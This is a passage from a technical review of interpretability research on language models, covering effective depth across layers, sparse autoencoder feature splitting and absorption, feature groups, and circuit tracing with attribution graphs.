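In a model with four layers whose effects are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4) / 10 = 2. If a harder question reversed the order of those effects, the score would rise to 3.

They calculated the score for 20 random questions at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of complex mathematics problems, and for 20 at each number of linked facts in MQuAKE. The score did not rise with difficulty on either dataset, though samples of this size could miss a small increase. MATH's difficulty levels are also an imperfect measure of depth of computation, since a harder problem may need more written steps instead of more work on each token.

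Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found much the same in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They saw no consistent shift towards later layers between commonsense questions, school mathematics and competition problems. They also found none in versions that DeepSeek had trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They suggest that these versions reason better because they can work through longer texts, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

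Their measurements also show that the boundary is uncertain, so "the second half" is only an approximate description of where refinement begins. In Qwen2.5-32B, on school mathematics, refinement began 73% of the way up the network by one measure and 91% or 94% by two others. In the smallest reasoning model, by one measure, the boundary was at layer 20 for commonsense questions, layer 1 for school mathematics and layer 24 for competition problems.

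Transformers can avoid this pattern. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps did use deeper layers. The effect was stronger in models that learned to predict only the answers and not the questions, and in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same weights in several layers. Further training of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic made little difference. The evidence from the small models is thin, since the researchers examined four examples by hand, but it suggests that the usual training of large models is at least partly responsible for the pattern.

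### What a deeper model gains

Deeper models generally perform better, and Csordás and colleagues found this pattern in a comparison of 132 open models. To test whether the extra layers do something new, they used two independently trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. They trained a linear map from each layer of the smaller model to each layer of the larger one, 1,344 maps in all, and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's vectors.

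Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. The researchers conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps. That is a reasonable reading, but the experiment covered a single pair of models and shows only where the best match lies. The larger model could still have features at every depth that the smaller one lacks.

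Comparing deep and shallow models is also difficult because extra layers add parameters, and larger models tend to do better whatever their shape. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) built three families of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. They kept the number of parameters constant within each family by making the MLPs narrower as they added layers. They trained the models on web text, then on four tasks that require new combinations of familiar parts.

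In a task called COGS, for example, the model translates sentences into logical notation. Some test sentences use a word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as an object when the training examples had it only as a subject. Others have a new structure, such as relative clauses nested more deeply than in training.

Petty and colleagues found that deeper models were better at compositional generalization, even when compared at points in training where they predicted ordinary text equally well. In all three model families, performance levelled off quickly, after four to six layers on COGS and after two to four on two other tasks. On the fourth task, turning active sentences into passive ones, the effect of depth was too variable to identify a limit. Csordás and colleagues incorrectly cite Petty and colleagues as finding that depth does not help with compositional generalization.

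Nearly all the benefit was for words in new roles. Even deep models in the largest family consistently failed on new structures, which is where extra layers should help most if each one adds a level of nesting. As with Yao and Koller's results, the notation may account for some of the difficulty, because a version of COGS with simpler logical notation was one of the tasks that needed only two to four layers. The models were also small by current standards. For predicting ordinary text, the best depth grew from 5 layers in the smallest family to 24 in the largest, so larger models could benefit from more layers for some purposes.

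### What the late layers do

Refining a prediction can include choosing the answer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) studied four open models with a more accurate version of the logit lens that uses a trained linear map for each layer. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options ranked highest within roughly the first half of the network, and the models settled on one of them later.

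An intervention in Pythia 6.9B supported this division. While the model answered a multiple-choice question, the researchers replaced the vector at the answer's position with the vector from the same layer of another run, in which the model judged the sentiment of a text. The model still answered A, B, C or D when the vector came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a late one. The set of possible answers was therefore fixed partway through the layers, although the evidence that the model chooses between them in the later layers comes mostly from the lens.

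Gupta and colleagues also argue that harder predictions use more layers. Function words and punctuation became readable in earlier layers than nouns and verbs, and the first token of an answer such as "New York City" became readable later than the rest. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the constant depth scores, because a prediction can settle early even if later layers continue to process the input. Some early predictions may also be correct only because the model defaults to common tokens, which include many function words. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions.

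The late layers could also represent grammar in a different form rather than lose it. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala et al., 2026) examined this in Llama-Krikri-8B, a Greek and English model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In Greek, a clause meaning "that the woman saw" can also have the order "that saw the woman", because the case ending still marks the woman as the one who saw. The researchers used 128 sentences to compare the usual subject-first order with the less common verb-first order.

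Probes distinguished the usual word order from the unusual one best in the middle layers, and their accuracy fell towards chance in the final layers. The researchers then trained a probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on earlier layers, where it did worse than chance at ranking the sentences by word order. Lost information alone would not explain this. The signs of the probe's weights reversed around layer 22, so the measurements that indicated the unusual order before that layer indicated the usual order after it.

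Zacharopoulos and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards the usual word order. They emphasize that in the early layers where the late-layer probe's ranking was significantly worse than chance, it classified 99.3% of the unusual sentences as usual. But it also classified 98.0% of the usual sentences as usual, so it gave nearly every sentence the same label. The probe's only inputs for each sentence and layer were the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the activations. A general change in the size or spread of the vectors could reverse how these numbers relate to word order without any change in how the model represents grammar. The reversal suggests that the format changes, but showing that the model converts sentences to the usual order would require an intervention, as the researchers acknowledge.

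It makes sense that representations become less abstract towards the final layers, since the network has to output a particular token. In large models, the evidence supports a rougher version of the division that Parley found in models trained on an artificial grammar, in which early layers combine information from context and later layers turn it into a prediction. It doesn't support the idea that each additional layer is a higher level of abstraction, or that a model with twice as many layers can handle twice as many levels of structure.

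## Do the features inside a model form groups and families?

Features form groups by subject matter. In Gemma 2 2B, features that are active in the same documents also tend to point in similar directions. Families, with a general feature above several specific ones, are harder to establish. Researchers find most features with sparse autoencoders, which tend to break up general features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

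A probe needs someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train on vectors recorded at one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after layer 12. Its encoder turns each vector *x* into a much longer list of activations, one per feature:

*f = ReLU(Ex + a)*,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. A feature "fires" when its activation is above 0. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

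*x̂ = Df + c*.

Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, also called its decoder vector, and *a* and *c* are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

*L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ*.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activations times a constant, *λ*, and it penalizes using many features at once. Researchers usually hold the decoder vectors at length 1, because longer vectors would allow smaller activations, which would lower the penalty without reducing the number of features used. A common alternative, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations.

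In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, about 28 times the number of dimensions in the model's residual stream, and they allowed between 60 and 120 features to fire at a time. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts on which it fires most strongly. They often have one language model describe these texts and another use the description to predict where the feature will fire.

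The loss is lowest when a few features reconstruct the input accurately. It has no term for meaning, so minimizing it doesn't always produce one feature per concept.

### How a larger dictionary breaks up general features

A small dictionary might have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one might have separate features for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics as a whole. This is called *feature splitting*.

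Suppose passages about algebra have the vector (1, 0.5) and passages about geometry have (1, −0.5). A single mathematics feature pointing along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.25 on both. Adding features for the differences would remove the error, but two features would then fire on every passage. If the dictionary has enough room, separate features for algebra and geometry are the most efficient arrangement, because they remove the error with only one feature firing per passage. Jin and colleagues object that this arrangement hides the general concept, which may be the one the model uses.

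In *feature absorption*, the general feature survives but stops firing where a more specific feature takes its place. This is more misleading, because the general feature still looks intact. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along one axis and everything else about snakes along another, and its vector for "snake" is (3, 4). A dictionary could represent that vector in either of these ways:

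| | "Starts with S" feature | "Snake" feature | Features firing | Sum of activations | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 3, along (1, 0) | 4, along (0, 1) | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Absorbed | 0 | 5, along (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the separate features have a penalty of 7*λ* and the absorbed version only 5*λ*. Under TopK, absorption frees one of the *k* places for another feature. Training therefore favours a "snake" feature that includes the first letter, and a "starts with S" feature that fires on "song" and "silver" but not on "snake". A researcher who relied on the "starts with S" feature might conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "snake", although the model's vector still has a 3 on the "starts with S" axis.

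Jin and colleagues prove the general case. For positive activations *p* and *q* along perpendicular directions, a single combined feature has the activation √(*p*² + *q*²), which is always less than *p + q*. The proof compares arrangements that reconstruct equally well. It doesn't show how often training reaches the absorbed one, but Jin and colleagues cite Chanin and colleagues (2024), who found absorption in hundreds of sparse autoencoders.

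Absorption works here because every "snake" token starts with S, so the "snake" feature can always also represent "starts with S". Similarly, every owl is a bird, so an "owl" feature can also represent "bird". Sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for finding features, are therefore least reliable for nested concepts.

### Dictionaries with a hierarchy built in

Bussmann and colleagues responded with the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after nested dolls. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) explain in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that the dictionary has a fixed order, and training adds up the reconstruction errors for several prefixes of it, such as the first 2,000 features, the first 10,000 and all of them. The early features must therefore give a reasonable reconstruction without the later ones.

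This penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest prefix includes the "starts with S" feature but not the "snake" feature. For the vector (3, 4), that prefix has a squared error of 16 if "starts with S" fires and 25 if it doesn't.

Researchers test such designs by measuring absorption and splitting, and by replacing the original vector with its reconstruction to see whether the language model's predictions get worse. In Jin and colleagues' comparison on Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka design had the least absorption and splitting but was the only one that worsened the model's predictions. Martin-Linares and Ling describe the Matryoshka design's reconstruction on the same model as competitive, so the size of this loss is open to dispute.

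Jin and colleagues' own method keeps the ordinary dictionary and adds a penalty calculated across many tokens. For each feature, it squares the activations on those tokens, adds them up and takes the square root. The penalty is the total across features. Suppose ten words start with S, one of them "snake", and each has a 3 on the S axis. With separate features, the S feature contributes 3√10 and the "snake" feature 4, a total of about 13.5. With absorption, they contribute 3√9 and 5, a total of 14, so absorption now gets the larger penalty. The penalty applies only to features with similar decoder vectors, since otherwise it would merge unrelated concepts. It reduced absorption without harming reconstruction, but by less than the Matryoshka design did. The mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they checked.

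A dictionary can instead choose the features for each vector by *matching pursuit*, an older algorithm which picks the feature that best matches the vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. A child picked after its parent then describes only what the parent left out. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) report that on artificial data with a known hierarchy, the matching-pursuit design of Costa and colleagues (2025) recovered structure that standard and Matryoshka dictionaries could not fully reconstruct.

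In Cao and colleagues' tests on a real model, GPT-2 Small, matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction of the four designs they compared, but it had more splitting and absorption than plain TopK, and its features were harder to interpret. The snake example suggests a reason. If the dictionary already contains the absorbed vector (0.6, 0.8), the algorithm picks it first, because it matches with a strength of 5 against 3 for "starts with S", and that leaves nothing to explain.

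Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each feature has at most one parent, at an earlier level, and a feature with a parent can fire only when that parent fires. As in the Matryoshka design, the training loss includes the reconstruction error at every level. Training also periodically moves children that never fire to new parents, favouring parents whose tokens have a large total error.

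They designed it after finding a flaw in the usual test for parent and child features. That test measures *coverage*, the share of a child's firings in which the parent also fires. One feature in GPT-2 Small fired mainly on words for times, such as "today" and "morning". It had perfect coverage of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", but only because it also fired faintly on political words. Another feature, which had no discernible meaning, fired on about 20% of all tokens and so covered most other features.

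Cao and colleagues therefore also train a probe to recognize the tokens on which the child fires, and require the decoder vectors of both parent and child to align with the probe's direction. Alignment wouldn't be enough without coverage, because a feature for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" was closer to the probe direction for "Monday" than the time feature was.

By this standard, the Tree SAE contained substantially more genuine pairs than the other designs. It roughly matched the Matryoshka dictionaries on splitting and absorption, and had better reconstruction. But the test for pairs favours the Tree SAE, because the researchers built it to meet both conditions. Its parent feature fires on every token given to the probe as an example of the child. A hierarchy from an outside source, such as WordNet, would be a fairer test. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that the rigid tree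 leaves more features that never fire, and that some of its pairs still fail the second condition. Because each feature can have only one parent, the design can't put "owl" under both "bird" and "nocturnal animal".

### Features that fire in the same documents

Looking for groups requires fewer assumptions than looking for parents. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked whether features that fire in the same documents also have similar decoder vectors. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

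They ran 50,000 documents through the model, divided each into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which features fired in each block. For every pair of features they calculated the *phi coefficient*, a correlation for yes-or-no data:

*φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁ n₀ m₁ m₀)*.

Here *n₁₁* is the number of blocks in which both features fire, *n₀₀* is the number in which neither fires, and *n₁₀* and *n₀₁* are the numbers in which only the first or only the second fires. In the denominator, *n₁* and *n₀* are the numbers of blocks with and without the first feature, and *m₁* and *m₀* are the same for the second. Suppose two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they fired independently, they would be expected to share 10 blocks, which gives *φ* = 0. If they share 50, *φ* is (50 × 850 − 50 × 50) / 90,000, or about 0.44.

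Li and colleagues then treated the features as a network, with *φ* as the strength of each link, and split it into groups using *spectral clustering*. This method uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links to place strongly linked features close together, then groups features by their positions. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English features split into one group for scientific papers and another for short messages and dialogue.

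Since this procedure never used the decoder vectors, the researchers could check the groups against them in two ways:

- They clustered the features again, this time by the angles between their decoder vectors, and compared the two sets of groups. Their measure, *adjusted mutual information*, is 1 when two groupings are identical and averages 0 when they agree only by chance.
- They trained a linear classifier to predict a feature's group from its decoder vector, and tested it on the 20% of features they had held back.

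For comparison, they shuffled the group labels in the first test and replaced the decoder vectors with random ones in the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these baselines. The match is therefore not an accident, but it could still be weak, because with 16,000 features even weak agreement would be far outside the range of shuffled labels.

Feature splitting could account for part of the match. If a dictionary has replaced one mathematics feature with several, the new features will point in similar directions and fire in the same documents. The groups are also very broad. They collect features by subject, and a group for code and mathematics doesn't show that any feature in it is more general than another.

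Smaller patterns were harder to find. Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms like "man, woman, king, queen" among the features, and at first found mostly noise. Word length was one cause in the model's early layers. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", which distorted the step from country to capital. The parallelograms became much clearer after they removed the directions that carried such differences, using a method that relied on knowing which word pairs belonged together.

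### Families from a co-firing graph

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used co-firing to look for families. Their vectors did not come from the layers of a language model. Each one represented the whole abstract of a scientific paper, as encoded by an OpenAI model made for searching text. They trained separate dictionaries on about 272,000 abstracts from astronomy and 153,000 from computer science, then built families as follows:

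1. Count how many abstracts each pair of features shares, divide by how often one of them fires, and discard weak links.
2. Keep only the strongest links that connect the features without forming a loop. This is called a maximum spanning tree.
3. Point each link from the feature that fires more often to the one that fires less often.
4. Follow the links down from each feature at the top to collect its family. Then remove the parents and repeat, to find smaller families.

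The typical family had five to seven features. In a real family, each child feature should fire with its parent more often than with its siblings. In astronomy, parents and children fired together about 7 to 12 times as often as siblings did. In computer science the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5, and the largest dictionary showed almost no such pattern.

The procedure would return trees from any set of co-firing features, because it removes loops and sets the direction of each link by frequency. The ratios are better evidence, but they don't appear to correct for frequent features co-firing more with everything. Cao and colleagues' criticism of coverage also applies here, because co-firing is the only evidence that links parent and child.

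O'Neill and colleagues also strengthened or weakened features in the vector for a search query. Changing a whole family altered the search results about as accurately as changing a single feature. Changing a family worked better than having a language model reword the query, but only when the aim was to weaken a topic.

### Groups whose members rarely fire together

Grouping features by whether they fire together can miss some groups entirely. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary along a curve or surface. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved a vector gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shape affects the model's output.

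A sparse autoencoder can represent such a circle with a few features that fire together and jointly give the position on it. It can also use many local features, one for each small stretch of the circle. A "Wednesday" feature and a "Friday" feature would then belong to the same group even though they almost never fire on the same token. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mix the two arrangements, with some stretches divided too finely and others covered several times.

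Bhalla and colleagues looked for these groups by fitting an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each pair of features a coupling, which is positive if they fire together more than the rest of the Ising model predicts and negative if they fire together less. Strong couplings of either sign suggest that two features are related. On artificial data with known shapes, the couplings sorted the features into the correct groups. The researchers report that the method also found both known and new shapes in a real language model.

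Li and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using blocks of 256 tokens, because a document that mentions Wednesday may well mention Friday too. But such blocks can't be used to tell a shared topic from a shared shape.

### Similar features, different effects

Features in the same group can affect the model's output differently. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed single features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores for the next token changed. Removing a given feature always subtracts varying amounts of the same direction from the residual stream, but the later layers can respond differently each time.

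Few features had a consistent effect across contexts. Hoang and colleagues distinguish features tied to a fact, such as the country a city is in, from features tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The effects of fact features more often stayed within a few directions, though usually more than one, while those of operation features were mostly scattered. The scatter makes sense for copying, which should favour different words in different prompts.

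A set of features can matter jointly for a task even if none of them pushes the output in a fixed direction. In one task, the prompt labeled each of several sets of words, and the model had to produce the right label when a set reappeared. On questions that the model normally got right, removing nine operation features together reduced its accuracy to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average.

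### Does the tool create the structure?

Except for the circle of weekdays, these groups are made up of dictionary features, so their structure could come from the dictionary or the text rather than from anything the model learned.

Training a dictionary on a language model with random weights would help check whether these groups reflect anything the model learned. Even an untrained model gives the token "theorem" the same starting vector every time, so a dictionary could assign it a feature. That feature would tend to fire in the same documents as one for "equation", because mathematical writing uses both words. Groups of features that fire together should therefore appear even in an untrained model. It is harder to explain in this way why features that fire together also have similar directions, since random weights give the two words unrelated starting vectors. But random attention heads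 would still mix some of the surrounding text into each word's vector, which could make their directions similar, and Li and colleagues' comparisons with shuffled labels and random directions don't rule this out.

According to Hoang and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) instead randomized the dictionary, freezing parts of sparse autoencoders at their random starting values, and found that these did about as well as fully trained ones at editing a model's behaviour and supplying features for probes. Good scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. The finding also limits what can be concluded from Hoang and colleagues' nine features, because their control used other features from the same trained dictionary. It is less of a problem for Li and colleagues, because random decoder vectors were one of their baselines and did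 far worse.

Leask and colleagues (2025) raised another problem: dictionaries of different sizes don't share one set of basic units. In Martin-Linares and Ling's summary, larger dictionaries contain many features that are only narrower versions of features in smaller ones. Another sparse autoencoder, applied to the features, can often rewrite one as a mixture of a few simpler parts, such as "red triangle" into "red" and "triangle". O'Neill and colleagues saw something similar in the abstracts they studied. Some features recurred almost unchanged in a larger dictionary, while others covered only part of what their nearest match in the smaller dictionary covered. If the units change with dictionary size, the families built from them will change too.

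Bhalla and colleagues reply that we should expect dictionaries to disagree when concepts lie on curves, because two dictionaries can divide the same circle at different points and both describe it correctly. This is a good answer for weekdays and colours. As a general defence, though, it could excuse almost any disagreement unless researchers also show that the different dictionaries recover the same shape.

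Martin-Linares and Ling looked for features that stay useful when training restarts. They trained a Matryoshka dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, kept the features that contributed most to the model's predictions, and restarted training with those features' encoder directions fixed and everything else randomly reinitialized. After seven rounds, 197 of about 65,000 features had been selected in both of the last two. This shows that those features remained useful, but because their directions were carried over each time, it doesn't show that separate training runs would find them.

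In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) found related structure in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B without using a sparse autoencoder. They built 32 directions from pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard, by averaging the differences between the two words' vectors. They then compared these directions with a survey in which people had rated 360 words on the same scales. Two directions were more closely aligned when people's ratings on the matching scales were more strongly correlated. The top three dimensions captured more than 45% of the directions' variation in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if all 32 directions had been at right angles.

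The alignment also affected the models' answers. When the researchers pushed a word's representation towards "beautiful", the model became more likely to associate the word with other qualities that had nearby directions. The size of these side effects varied with the angles between the directions, though all the effects were weaker in the larger model. Relations between features can therefore exist in a model and influence its output even if no dictionary created them. However, Kozlowski and Boutyline chose their 32 scales in advance, so their result supports related directions in general but can't confirm any particular family that a sparse autoencoder finds.

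## How do features and attention heads join into circuits?

Parts of a model join into a circuit when one adds a vector to the residual stream and another responds to that vector. Features that fire in the same documents may never interact this way, so researchers have to trace the connections between them. The simplest well-understood case involves two attention heads.

### Two heads that continue a repeated pattern

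An *induction head* is the second of the two heads that complete "dax wug fep dax" with "wug". *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) credits Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Olsson and colleagues (2022) with introducing these heads, in small models built only from attention layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which an induction head continues with "Sally".

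An attention head computes three vectors for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the relevance of each earlier token by taking the dot product of the current token's query with the earlier token's key. To turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. It then mixes the values in those proportions.

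The first-layer head marks each token with the one before it. If every word and punctuation mark is one token, the example has 14 tokens, and some of them now hold this information:

| Position | Token | Previous token, added by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Aunt | visiting |
| 6 | Sally | Aunt |
| 7 | . | Sally |
| 13 | , | sad |
| 14 | Aunt | , |

The second-layer head computes its queries from the middle column and its keys from the last column. At position 14 the query represents "Aunt", and the only matching key is at position 6, where the token is "Sally". Suppose a match scores 5 and the other 13 tokens score 0. "Sally" then gets *e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + 13) of the weight, or 92%. The values come from the middle column, so the head adds a vector for "Sally", and the unembedding gives that token a high score.

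Without the first head, all 14 scores would be 0 and each token would get about 7% of the weight. A single head that matched identical tokens would also fail, because it would find the first "Aunt" and copy "Aunt".

Here the first head's output feeds into the second head's keys, which changes where the second head attends. In other circuits, an earlier head's output can feed into a later head's queries, which also changes where that head attends, or into its values, which changes what it copies.

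### Replacing the MLPs with readable parts

Heads are too coarse a unit for most circuits, because one head can have many unrelated roles. MLP neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a *cross-layer transcoder*.

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives. A transcoder receives the vector that enters an MLP and tries to produce the vector that comes out, again using only a few features at a time. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The substitute output for layer *ℓ* is

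*ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) f(1) + D(2→ℓ) f(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) f(ℓ)*,

where *f(k)* lists the activations of the features that read at layer *k*, and the columns of *D(k→ℓ)* are the vectors that those features add at layer *ℓ*.

Replacing the real outputs with these gives a *replacement model*. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. Small errors in each layer build up in the layers above.

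For a single prompt, the researchers can make the substitute model match the original exactly. They record the difference between the real and substitute outputs at each layer and token, then add it back as an *error node*. They also freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the model's vectors at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee the match, so the match doesn't show that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

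### What the edges measure

An attribution graph links the active features to the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the most probable outputs. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

*A(s→t) = a(s) w(s→t)*,

where *a(s)* is the source's activation and *w(s→t)* is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target's input. To get *w*, Ameisen and colleagues add up every direct route from *s* to *t*, including those through the frozen attention heads. Routes that pass through another feature count as separate edges.

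Freezing makes these routes linear, so a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. The feature fires only if this sum is above its threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6. Each edge is the activation times the weight, so the edges are 1.5 and 1.2. If the threshold is 2, the total of 2.7 makes "say Austin" fire, but neither input would be enough alone. Because of the threshold, an edge can understate a feature's importance. Removing "Texas" would reduce the activation of "say Austin" from 2.7 to 0, even though its edge is only 1.5.

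Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which parts to keep, the researchers ignore the signs of the edges and rescale each node's inputs to add up to 1. If *N* is the table of rescaled weights, the total influence of each node on each other node, over routes of any length, is

*N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. For example, suppose "Dallas" supplies 50% of the input to "Texas", "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 70% of the input to the output "Austin". This route contributes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. If "Dallas" also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence is 0.31.

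Removing the nodes with little influence typically makes a graph ten times smaller and reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin, or it could have identified Texas first and then its capital. In the second case, Texas would be the *bridge entity*, the unstated item that links the two facts.

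To make the graph readable, the researchers sorted features with similar meanings and roles into groups called *supernodes*. The main connections were then:

- "Dallas" activates "Texas".
- "Capital" activates "say a capital", a group that makes the names of capitals more probable.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" activate "say Austin", which makes "Austin" more probable.

"Texas" and "say a capital" also promoted "Austin" directly, as did "Dallas", so the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut at once.

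These connections belong to the replacement model, so the researchers tested them in Haiku itself. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital.

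They then replaced the bridge entity, Texas, with California. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the California features. In the original prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, although places that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

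The swap is good evidence for the two-step route. "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced "Sacramento". Suppressing "say a capital" changed the kind of word the model produced, which counts against the explanation that California features might promote "Sacramento" in any context because the two words occur together. Neither test shows whether the training text had already put the two facts together. Testing that requires experiments that control what a model learns.

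### Groups drawn by hand

Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to push later features in the same direction. Such a group is a small network, so the simplified Dallas graph, which connects several of these groups, is a network of networks. The features and edges come from a trained transcoder and a formula, but people decided which features to group together.

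Those decisions depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for this task, so they treated the three as one. One of the Texas features in Haiku responds to law and government in Texas. It can be grouped with the other Texas features for a question about Dallas, but a question about legislation might need a different grouping.

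Grouping features into supernodes also compensates for feature splitting. The researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active on all of them, although many features promoted the word in particular contexts. Without supernodes, a graph would make a single operation look like many unrelated ones.

### Can software draw the groups?

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their output vectors or their connections, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. Grouping features by hand takes one to two hours per graph. Later researchers have tried to automate the grouping in open models, helped by the software that accompanied Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have also replicated and extended the original work, and published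 their results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by what they do in the circuit. For each neuron, they calculated which input tokens drove it and which possible outputs it promoted. They scored each pair of neurons for similarity on both measures and combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. This separates neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions. With 64 groups, no pair of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under simpler clustering methods.

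A language model then labelled the groups. To score a label, another model used it to predict which tokens would drive the group or how the group would affect the output. On the state capitals task, the automatic labels predicted the inputs about as well as human labels did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and the outputs better (0.81 and 0.65). Arora and colleagues chose the number of groups by hand, so the process still involves some human judgement.

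Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, grouped features by how they responded to a few related prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature fired on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, so it could have been detecting that word. In other prompts it also fired on "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital". Fixed rules therefore classified it as a "say capital" feature.

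They tested the groups with swaps like the one from Texas to California. For each of 49 states, they suppressed the features for that state and activated those from the Dallas graph to try to change the answer to Austin. This worked for 40 states when the Dallas features were grouped automatically and 38 when people grouped them. It never worked with random features. The groups for the original states were automatic in both cases, so the test only partly compares automatic grouping with human grouping.

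Across all pairs of states, the swaps succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features. The rate was 77.8% for book authors but only 18.9% for the first names of painters. A swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of feature groups worked, after a search for an effective strength. Some combinations included features for the answer itself, and activating "Austin" features to get "Austin" is little evidence of an intermediate step. The overall rate is therefore better evidence that the labels fit the features than that the model reasons in two steps.

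*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler pipeline. GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five examples of text that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini then sorts the descriptions into supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features, and checks for groups to merge or remove. Annotating a small graph costs about five cents.

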